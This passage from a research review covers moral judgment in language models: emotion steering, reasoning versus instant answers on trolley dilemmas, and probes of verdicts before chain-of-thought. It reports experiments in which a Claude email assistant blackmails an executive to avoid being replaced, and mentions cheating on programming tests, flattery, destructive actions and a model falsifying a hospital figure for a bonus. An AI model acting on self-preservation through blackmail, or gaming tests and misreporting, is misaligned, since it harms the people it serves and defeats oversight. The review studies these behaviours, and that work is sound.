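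Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tried to keep the emotion irrelevant to the moral scenario. They preceded each scenario with a short story about something else, such as a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work. They used ten negative, ten positive and ten neutral stories, and also ran the scenarios without one.

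In easy scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, negative stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the action that follows the moral rule by over 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the drop was not much more than 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all.

Emotional tone mattered more when the models judged other people. Negative stories raised Qwen3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong by over 20 percentage points compared with no story, and by over 15 compared with a neutral one. The stories had no reliable effect on GPT-4.1 in this task.

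The two results are hard to explain with an alarm against harm. After a negative story, models condemned other people more, as an alarm might cause, but they were also more likely to choose the wrong action themselves. A simpler explanation is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a character who has had a bad morning might behave worse and judge others more harshly. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing, it considered whether the user might be "in a bad mood". It was partly predicting what someone would do instead of judging what they should do.

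Emotion can also favour breaking a rule. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added vivid suffering, such as "terrified screams", to dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would relieve it. Most of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points across the study's three kinds of added context. In a survey of 132 people, the vivid versions had a similar effect (10.5 points). This is consistent with the vmPFC findings, because the emotion here concerns the people the act would help. But screams also suggest that the suffering is severe and urgent, so the description changes the facts as well as the tone. Sauter and Schirmer did not test similar additions that were irrelevant to the dilemma.

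### Emotion vectors in Claude

Changing emotion signals inside the model avoids some of these problems because the prompt stays the same. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that varied strongly in neutral text.

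The resulting vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers.

The team then steered an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of a hidden state, raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

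Subtracting the "nervous" vector gave the result most like vmPFC damage. The model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations about it. However, the blackmail served the assistant's own survival, and vmPFC patients still reject nearly all selfish harms. Subtracting the vector may simply have made the model less cautious. The experiments measured blackmail, cheating on programming tests and flattery of users, but not verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas.

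Emotion vectors also affect preferences that have little to do with harm. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, from formatting data to defrauding elderly people, and steered it with emotion vectors while it read some of them. The "blissful" vector increased the model's preference for those activities, and the "hostile" vector reduced it. The vectors could be changing a general representation of good and bad that many kinds of judgment share. Liga and colleagues found that adding a direction for good or bad shifted both moral and non-moral judgments in all 14 of their models. If an emotion vector contains part of that direction, it could change a moral verdict without acting as an alarm.

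### Emotion or situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may track situations that people describe in emotional language. A "desperate" vector, for instance, might represent having few options left. Peiris draws on experiments in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A vector for perfectionism, a trait rather than an emotion, also reduced destructive actions. Peiris thinks that the negative-emotion and perfectionism vectors both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.

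The Tylenol result fits either interpretation, since 8,000 mg is both frightening and dangerous. The difference would matter a great deal in the footbridge case. If a "terrified" vector carries the information that someone is about to die, removing it might make the model choose to push because it no longer represents the man's death, whereas the vmPFC patients understood the situation.

According to Peiris, Anthropic's explanation is that negative emotion vectors push the model to "stop and think". If that is right, negative emotion promotes deliberation in this model, whereas in Greene's account the two compete.

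### Finding a direction is easier than controlling it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how models express emotions, using input texts that contain no emotion words, so differences in the model's activity are less likely to come from the wording. They changed the emotion in the generated text, but a model that writes in a less fearful tone could still reach the same moral verdict.

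Removing an emotion signal may also be harder than finding one. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked for two kinds of empathy in three models: understanding what another person is going through, and responding to it with feeling. Both were easy to decode. In Qwen, adding the direction for emotional response raised an automated score of that response by 26% of the gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts, but the increase was only 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Removing the same direction from every layer did not reliably lower the score in any of the three models.

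The study did not measure moral verdicts, but it points to a problem for studies that do. If researchers remove an empathy direction and the model's verdict on the footbridge dilemma stays the same, the model may still have most of its empathy. The researchers would need separate evidence that the removal worked, much as Moretto's skin measurements showed that the patients' emotional response was missing.

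### Steering that changed moral verdicts

Sauter and Schirmer measured how an "emotional" vector changed Llama-3.1-8B's moral verdicts. They built the vector from the difference between the model's hidden states for the vivid and plain versions of each dilemma. Subtracting it made the model less likely to break the rule, and adding it made the model more likely to do so. General ability fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

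This result is less informative because of how they built the vector. They gave more weight to dilemmas in which vivid suffering had raised the probability of rule-breaking, and no weight to those in which it had not, so the vector may mostly represent "break the rule". They also built vectors for consequences and for personal relationships. Using these in place of the emotional vector, a version of the test Xu and Sun applied to ethical frameworks, would show whether emotion specifically matters.

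In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) came closer to reproducing the profile of a person who understands emotions but doesn't care. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to answer personality questions as a manipulative person and as a kind one, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differed between the two sets of answers. They strengthened three features, which represented manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. The model's score for callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 on a five-point scale, while its score for recognising emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

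The model also responded to ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas, five times each. The table shows how often it accepted the harm, and the utilitarian tendency U and deontological tendency D calculated from those rates.

| Condition | Accepts harm, congruent | Accepts harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Three features strengthened | 48% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
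| Three features weakened | 40% | 36% | −0.04 | 0.62 |
| Features chosen by their labels | 46% | 56% | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Strengthening the features lowered D and hardly changed U. But U was zero to begin with, so the model was not using outcomes to decide these dilemmas, and the experiment could not show that steering reduces reluctance to harm while sparing this ability. The model also became just as willing to accept harms that bring no overall benefit, unlike the vmPFC patients.

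Weakening the same features also made the model accept more harm, as did strengthening features that Berg and Lulla had picked by labels such as "Threats" and "Narcissistic". Many kinds of interference may therefore have this effect, and they do not report steering with random features for comparison.

The steered model's rates are close to those of random answers, but its answers were not random. It accepted two pairs of dilemmas before steering, three more pairs changed to acceptance under steering, and five never changed. Berg and Lulla describe the three that changed, which include smothering a baby to avoid capture, as personal violations that benefit the person who commits them. The five that never changed include swerving a car into pedestrians, which resembles a trolley problem, but also harsh interrogation, which is fairly personal. With so few scenarios, the pattern only suggests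 that personal harms are more sensitive to steering. The features also represent manipulation and disregard for rules, so steering them does not isolate the effect of an emotion.

### An experiment on the footbridge

These studies don't test the prediction, because none of them removed an independently identified emotion direction and compared the effect on the footbridge and switch dilemmas. Researchers could build vectors for fear, guilt and distress from stories that contain no moral dilemmas, then remove each one at the last token before the answer. In Sofroniew's experiments, vector activity at that token predicted the emotion in the reply better than activity at the end of the user's message (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

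The dilemmas should include newly written versions of both trolley cases, matched congruent cases and selfish harms. A drop in reluctance would have a different effect from a general weakening of moral evaluation. The hypothetical intact model described earlier had a weight on outcomes of 0.90 and a reluctance to harm of 1.30. Halving one or both gives these rates:

| | Accepts harm, congruent | Accepts harm, incongruent |
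|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10% | 40% |
| Reluctance halved | 18% | 56% |
| Reluctance and weight on outcomes both halved | 25% | 45% |

If removing emotion signals affects only a model's reluctance to cause harm, its acceptance of harm rises more in cases where the harm saves lives. If the removal weakens the model's evaluation in general, acceptance rises more in cases where the harm brings no overall benefit.

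*The Pain Axis* (2026) has a useful design for controls. It compares removing directions for pain, fear and negative emotion with removing a random direction, and measures how much of the target signal remains. Removing one fixed direction throughout the network eliminated the signal, but removing a different direction at each layer reduced it by only about 40%. In a footbridge study, researchers should also remove the shared direction for good and bad, to test whether fear or guilt has a separate effect. They should ask the model whether the man will die and how many workers will live, because a model that has lost those facts is not comparable to the patients.

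Researchers should run the test in instant mode first. If negative emotion makes a model stop and think, as Anthropic suggests, removing the emotion in thinking mode could change the verdict by shortening the reasoning, even if the emotion represents no objection to pushing the man.

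## How verdicts change when a model reasons before answering

Most experiments on models' internals have tested verdicts given without prior reasoning. Researchers have studied reasoned verdicts mainly by comparing models' answers to dilemmas when they write out their reasoning first and when they don't.

According to Greene's original account, deliberation favours the greater good and must overcome a strong aversion only in personal dilemmas. Written reasoning should therefore make a model more willing to push the man off the footbridge but hardly change its verdict on the switch. The evidence for this prediction in people is mixed. Bago and De Neys found that utilitarian answers usually come before deliberation, and Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to norms instead. If the prediction also fails for language models, that is not evidence that they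 differ from people.

### The same model in instant and thinking mode

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models on 100 scenarios, from trolley problems to flag burning and gene editing, and changed only the setting that controls reasoning. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts across modes. The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each answer.

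| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Verdicts rarely changed, and every model changed its framework more often than its verdict. The two models that wrote the most also changed their verdicts the most, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the length of their reasoning. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, so its result is poor evidence about long deliberation. Gemini's lowest setting still allows a little reasoning, so for that model Madur compared less reasoning with more.

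Some of these changes would have happened even if the mode had stayed the same. When a model answered each of the 100 scenarios three times in the same mode, its verdicts disagreed in up to 7 scenarios and its frameworks in 4 to 22. Taking the majority answer removes some of this noise. Comparing two separate sets of instant answers would show how much remains, but Madur doesn't report that comparison.

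The changes also had no clear direction. DeepSeek named utilitarianism in 43% of its instant answers and 48% of its reasoned ones. GPT-5.5 named both utilitarianism and deontology slightly more often after reasoning, and the other three models barely changed. None of these shifts was statistically reliable. The rate of changed verdicts includes moves both toward and away from accepting a harm, so it does not test the prediction directly, but it does limit how large the effect could be for these models and settings.

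All five models approved of the switch in instant mode, and only Gemini approved of pushing the man off the footbridge. The footbridge case was one of 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed in instant mode. On these scenarios, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 out of 10 in instant mode to 6.7 in thinking mode. Madur calls the increase suggestive, because it would not survive a correction for the number of tests in the study.

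Selection probably explains part of the drop in disagreement. Madur picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them once, and a second measurement will usually show less disagreement. Conversely, among the 79 scenarios with unanimous instant verdicts, the models disagreed on four in thinking mode.

### Did OpenAI's reasoning models turn utilitarian?

*Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) had reported a larger effect. The researchers compared GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought, with o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason first. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever in 42% of runs, and o1-mini did so in 99%. For the footbridge, the rates were 0% and 40%. The researchers asked whether smarter models might be more susceptible to "the moral arithmetic of utilitarianism".

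Their prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no, without describing the dilemma. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. In 1,000 runs, GPT-4o said "yes" to the lever 30% of the time and "no" 21% of the time. It refused or gave no clear answer in the other 49%, so its low rate of "yes" answers came mostly from these non-answers rather than from rejecting the harm. GPT-4o-mini, which also answers without reasoning, said "yes" 99% of the time.

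Himmelreich then varied the prompt and ran each version 100 times. One version described the whole scenario, and another asked whether the act is "morally permissible" instead of whether "I" should do it. The table shows how often each model accepted the sacrifice.

| Dilemma and prompt | GPT-4o (no reasoning) | GPT-4o-mini (no reasoning) | o3-mini (reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
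| Switch, original prompt | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Switch, scenario described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Switch, "morally permissible" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Footbridge, original prompt | 0% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Footbridge, scenario described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
| Footbridge, "morally permissible" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

The difference in the switch case disappeared with either new prompt. In the footbridge case it partly remained, because both reasoning models often accepted the push when the prompt described the scenario, while the other two models never did. The reasoning models' low acceptance rates on the original footbridge prompt were largely due to refusals, which made up 86% of o3-mini's responses and 55% of o3's.

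The results fit the prediction, with little change on the switch and a large change on the footbridge. But they compare different models with different training, rather than one model with and without reasoning. Wording also mattered about as much as reasoning. Changing the prompt moved o3's acceptance from 43% to 9%, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest acceptance without any reasoning. GPT-4o-mini may be an unreliable subject, though, because it still said "yes" 91% of the time in another version of the switch question, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

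Results varied even when the prompt was identical. GPT-4o's acceptance on the original switch prompt fell from 30% on March 5 to 14% on March 14, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version both times. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters around the model. A comparison of two modes should therefore alternate between them on the same day.

### Reasons and verdicts can move in opposite directions

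*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* compares reasons as well as verdicts. In each of its 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The researchers told each model either to think step by step and then decide, or to decide and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating all lives as equal or protecting the vulnerable.

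Among reasons written after the decision, the consequentialist share was 23 percentage points larger than the deontological share, compared with 5 points among reasons written before it. The earlier reasoning was therefore close to evenly split on average, although the paper describes it as favouring deontological principles. That description holds mainly in comparison with the later explanations, and in dilemmas about gender and social status.

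When models reasoned before deciding, they gave less consequentialist reasons but chose to save the larger group more often. The study scored decisions between groups of different sizes from 0, for always saving the smaller group, to 1, for always saving the larger. The average was 0.64 when models decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

The two results are compatible because a deontological reason can favour the larger group. For example, if a criminal's life counts as much as a doctor's, the car should save five criminals rather than one doctor. Models that appealed to equality more often also saved the larger group more often. The researchers suggest that a model that decides immediately relies on learned associations with kinds of people, and that step-by-step reasoning overrides these associations. This would resemble a change from intuition to deliberation, but the intuition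 would be a preference for doctors over criminals rather than an aversion to causing harm.

In these dilemmas somebody dies whatever the car does, and nobody has to push anyone. Under the prediction, reasoning should matter least in such impersonal cases, yet the score rose by 0.15. Either the prediction is wrong about where reasoning matters, or these dilemmas are too different from the trolley cases to test it.

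The researchers also compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models that they had only told to think step by step. Five of the six reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and all six scored higher on saving the larger group. Two of the comparisons used a single Qwen model with its thinking mode on or off, so a difference in weights cannot explain those two results. Prompted reasoning, by contrast, made reasons less consequentialist than explanations given after the answer.

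*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, also reports mixed results. It compared quick and reasoned answers to taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Models without reasoning were closer to human intuitions, while models with reasoning tended toward consequentialist or rule-based choices, sometimes at the expense of autonomy or privacy. This does not support the prediction, because the shift can be toward either kind of choice. It fits better with the idea that reasoning leads a model to apply an explicit principle, whether about outcomes or rules.

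### Acting against a considered judgment

A model can also reach a judgment by reasoning and then act against it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3-7B each of 248 scenarios in two separate conversations. In one, the model reasoned about what another person should do. In the other, it took that person's place and had to choose immediately with a single letter.

In one scenario, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. An average below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When put in Dana's place, it entered a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

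OLMo's usual action contradicted its judgment in 19% of the scenarios that gave a usable comparison, and in 10% of matched versions without the incentive. Reblitz-Richardson kept only scenarios in which OLMo took the wrong action at least some of the time, so the 19% is not a general rate of misconduct. The incentive's effect is barely distinguishable from zero on this measure, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of the answer letters, supports an effect.

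The models reasoned in writing before judging but not before acting, so part of the gap between acting and judging is a difference between reasoned and instant answers. To remove that part, Reblitz-Richardson asked five models to answer with a letter, without reasoning first, both when acting and when judging. The table shows how many percentage points the incentive added to the gap.

| Model | Gap added by the incentive |
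|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 (not detectable) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.1 (not detectable) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 (not detectable) |

These effects are small, but the test could have detected larger ones. When the prompt included an order to take the wrong action, every model's probability of taking it rose by about 50 percentage points or more. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference between them must come from later training.

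In the two models whose actions departed from their own judgment, reasoning first narrowed the gap. Reblitz-Richardson compared thinking about what was at stake with a control in which the models restated the situation within the same token limit. Thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong action by 8 points more than the control in OLMo and 35 points more in Llama, so the extra text alone cannot explain the change. Reasoning also lowered this probability when the models had no incentive to act wrongly, so it did more than counteract temptation. The effect sizes in the two models are not comparable, because OLMo reached the 512-token limit before finishing in 92% of runs. In OLMo, a single sentence naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

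In nearly all these scenarios, the action that followed the norm was also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 more in which following the norm causes more harm. In these, an absent person suffers a loss if the model follows a written approval procedure. The model can prevent the loss by openly departing from the procedure, and gains nothing for itself by doing so. It can also contact the approver, which respects the procedure but comes too late to prevent the loss.

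Reasoning made all three models tested on these scenarios less likely to depart from the procedure to prevent the loss. In OLMo, the probability of departing from the procedure fell by 8 points, and the probability of following it rose by 12. In Llama, the probability of departing fell by 5 points, and the probability of contacting the approver rose the most. GPT-OSS-20B departed from the procedure in 54% of scenarios when it had to answer immediately and in 25% after reasoning. Its answer switched between following and departing in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to following the procedure after reasoning.

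If deliberation generally favoured better outcomes over rules, reasoning should have moved these models toward the better outcome. The result does not fully refute that idea, because departing from the procedure harms nobody, so reasoning did not have to overcome an aversion to harm. The scenarios also all involve approval procedures, which assistants may have learned to respect for separate reasons. Even with these limits, it is the clearest case so far of reasoning moving a model away from the better outcome.

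### Reasoning compared with other changes to the question

Asking a model to reason also changes its prompt, and even trivial prompt changes can alter verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured both effects in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Four models without extended reasoning assigned blame in 100 Reddit posts about everyday conflicts, using five possible verdicts. When the prompt asked for a one-paragraph explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts changed. When the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put general instructions, 22.5% changed.

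By this measure, explaining first affected verdicts no more than moving the instructions did. About 8% of verdicts were unstable even with an unchanged prompt. A difference between instant and reasoned answers is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also test a prompt change unrelated to reasoning. Explaining first did, however, increase the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, from 15.2% to 20.5%, so the models less often put all the blame on one side.

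Models that reason at length were not much steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed with the format of the question. In scenarios where a model checked its own conclusion under all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% in scenarios where it did so under none. Ambiguous cases probably lead to both more checking and less stable verdicts, so this difference does not show that checking causes instability.

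The rates are much higher than Madur's, partly because a model choosing among five verdicts can change its answer in more ways than one choosing between two. Reddit posts about contested family quarrels are also harder to judge than many of Madur's scenarios, most of which got the same verdict from all five models.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) seems to compare models directly with intuitive and deliberative human verdicts. Three people voted on 100 everyday dilemmas, once from the dilemma alone ("System 1") and once after reading a bad consequence of each option ("System 2"). The models' decisions matched the System 1 majority in 62% to 88% of dilemmas and the System 2 majority about equally often.

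These votes differed in what people had read, not in how long they had to think, although "System 1" and "System 2" are common names for fast and slow thinking. The voters also agreed with one another only modestly in both votes (0.32 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The similar match rates are therefore not evidence that a model's verdicts resemble human intuition and deliberation equally.

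### Scores for outcomes, norms and harm

Discussion is another way to add deliberation, and Keshmirian and colleagues found that its effects matched the predicted pattern almost exactly. After copies of a model discussed a personal dilemma for six rounds, the odds of a more accepting rating were about 1.8 times as high as when the model judged alone. Acceptance did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas. Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, were already reasoning models, and discussion made them more accepting too.

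Discussion differs from private reasoning because a model has to respond to the other copies and work toward a shared answer. The CNI results described earlier are also evidence against Greene's explanation, since the rise did not come from greater sensitivity to consequences.

This caution applies to every comparison that counts only utilitarian answers, and none of the comparisons of instant and reasoned answers above used process dissociation or the CNI model. In the earlier worked example, a model's utilitarian answers rose from 40% to 72% only because its deontological tendency D fell. Utilitarian answers would rise by the same amount if reasoning instead raised the model's utilitarian tendency U from 0.30 to 0.67 and left D at 0.86. The model would then reject 95% of harms that bring no overall benefit, compared with 58% after the fall in D. Only the rise in U would mean that reasoning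 had given outcomes more influence.

In Himmelreich's footbridge results, the reasoning models' greater willingness to push could reflect more concern for the five workers or less reluctance to kill the man. A matched case in which pushing him saves nobody would help distinguish these explanations, provided the models didn't refuse to answer.

### Why a difference between modes does not show two pathways

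A reliable difference between instant and reasoned verdicts would show that the written reasoning, or something else that changes with the mode, affects the answer, but not that different components produce the two verdicts. GPT-4o's acceptance of the switch rose from 14% to 100% when Himmelreich described the case instead of naming it, but this gives little reason to think that GPT-4o has separate moral pathways for named and described dilemmas. Written reasoning likewise changes the text that comes before the answer.

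Reasoning can shift the verdicts on two dilemmas in opposite directions even when a single process produces both. The one-score system described earlier gives the switch a score of 1 and the footbridge −0.5, and accepts anything above zero. Suppose each calculation of a score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The system then accepts the switch 84% of the time and the footbridge 31% of the time. If reasoning lets it calculate each score four times, with independent errors, and take the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.5. It then accepts the switch 98% of the time and the footbridge 16% of the time. Reasoning has made the system more utilitarian about the switch and more deontological about the footbridge only by repeating the same calculation.

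Stable verdicts don't show that a model has only one pathway, either. Claude's verdict changed in only one of Madur's 100 scenarios, but two separate pathways that usually agree would give the same result. Distinguishing one pathway from two would require the double dissociation described earlier, with ablations in both modes.

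## Whether the verdict is already fixed before the reasoning is written

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral reasoning mostly justifies a verdict people have already reached by intuition. As Dasdan and colleagues summarize it, moral intuitions "fire rapidly and are followed by slower rationalization". Unlike Greene's account, this claim applies equally to utilitarian and deontological verdicts, because it concerns only the order of verdict and reasoning. If it holds for a language model, the model's instant and reasoned verdicts come from the same process, and the written reasoning only adds an argument for the verdict.

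Bago and De Neys tested whether people reach a verdict before they reason by asking them for two answers, but giving the first answer may influence the second. With a language model, researchers can look for an early verdict without asking for one. They train a probe to predict the final verdict from the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. Then they change that state and check whether the reasoning and the verdict also change.

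The second step is necessary because a probe could predict the verdict "wrong" just by detecting the cruelty in a prompt about mocking a crying child, even if the model reached that verdict only while writing its reasoning.

### Answers that a probe can read in advance

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether an action is acceptable (from Social Chemistry 101), whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the hidden state at the colon.

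The probe's direction was the average hidden state before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. Its score in the table is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For each model and task, the researchers also took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with either dots or a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models.

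| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to 2.6 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to 11.8 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 7.4 to 11.2 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logic | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to 24.2 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

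Only the task about acceptable actions is moral, and there the probe predicted the models' answers with a score above 0.99. After reasoning, the models agreed with the benchmark's labels about 86% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a probe that detected only the benchmark's labels would score about 0.86, so this probe also predicted most of the models' mistakes.

But the early answer was not fixed. Misleading reasoning overturned between a tenth and two fifths of the moral answers, even though the models had needed almost no reasoning to give them. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as held "defeasibly", meaning later text can override it.

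The logic task also shows that a poor probe score does not prove that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Two of the Qwen models never changed their answer when dots replaced the reasoning, yet the probe scored only about 0.7. These models may have computed the answer in the few forward passes between the colon and the answer.

### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. In all models and tasks, this flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, summarises the result as answers flipping in over half of cases. Random directions also flipped many answers, because enough interference makes a model guess, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time.

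The steered models often invented a premise to support the new answer. One Qwen model originally called "telling on people" inappropriate, but under steering it equated this with whistleblowing, which it called commendable, and approved. In other cases, the reasoning was correct but did not support the answer. A Gemma model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

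Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like the limes, the answer must have bypassed the written reasoning. But they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, so the vector may have pushed the model directly toward the word "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Many of the flips also look more like damage to the model's reasoning than rationalisation. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 only a false premise, and 40 only an unsupported conclusion.

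The experiment also changed the hidden states only during and after the reasoning, along a direction found beforehand. This shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not that the state before the reasoning normally determines it.

The direction on the moral task may represent a general evaluation rather than a decision. In the smallest Gemma model, Cox and colleagues found that the direction favours "benefit" on the "yes" side and "warning" and "nightmare" on the "no" side, among meaningless fragments. This fits Liga and colleagues' finding that moral verdicts rely on components used for evaluation in general.

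The results were quite different in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained this way mostly work out their answer in the text. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only one such model, but the results are a good reason not to generalise from the chat models to thinking modes.

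### Decisions about using a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found early decisions in models trained to reason, although the decisions did not concern moral questions. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B chose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. On two benchmarks, a probe that read the hidden state just before the first reasoning token scored above 0.90 for both models. Its predictions agreed with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, so the model's leaning usually stayed the same during the reasoning.

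Steering along the direction for using a tool changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. The researchers also steered Qwen3-4B in instant mode, and the table compares the share of decisions that changed at the greatest steering strength.

| Benchmark and direction of steering | Thinking mode | Instant mode |
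|---|---|---|
| When2Call, toward using a tool | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from using a tool | 49% | 18% |
| BFCL, toward using a tool | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from using a tool | 26% | 20% |

Steering changed the decision more easily when the model reasoned before answering. This is hard to explain if the decision was already fixed and the reasoning only justified it. The steering probably changed the reasoning, which then influenced the decision, although a longer response also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

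In one example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model answered that it could not play the song. With steering, its reasoning was that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed. Their labels agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen use a tool on When2Call, and 53 of those were labelled as containing invented facts, settings or intentions. When steering made Qwen avoid a tool, the most common change was prolonged hesitation.

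Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation, which implies that the model decided first. But their vector acted throughout the reasoning, so an invented intention could equally have led the model to use the tool.

Jo found a clearer case of reasoning that fails to correct an early answer. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Thinking mode hardly helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came from it. Jo also looked for an early leaning using a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states. Just before Qwen3-8B gave its recommendation, the second model read its hidden states as "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in five of six that ended in "drive".

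Jo suggests that the model leans toward walking by default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides this late. But when the method reads "walk" immediately before the model recommends driving, it may instead be detecting an association with the question rather than the current decision. Six runs of one question cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Arithmetic answers that build up

Arithmetic gives the opposite result. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen2.5-3B solve 200 school maths problems in writing, stopped it after each step and asked for the final answer. It was right 1.5% of the time before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after its full reasoning. After the first step, it could give fewer than 4% of the answers it eventually got right, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. On nearly all the problems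 they solved, these models could not have been justifying an answer they already had.

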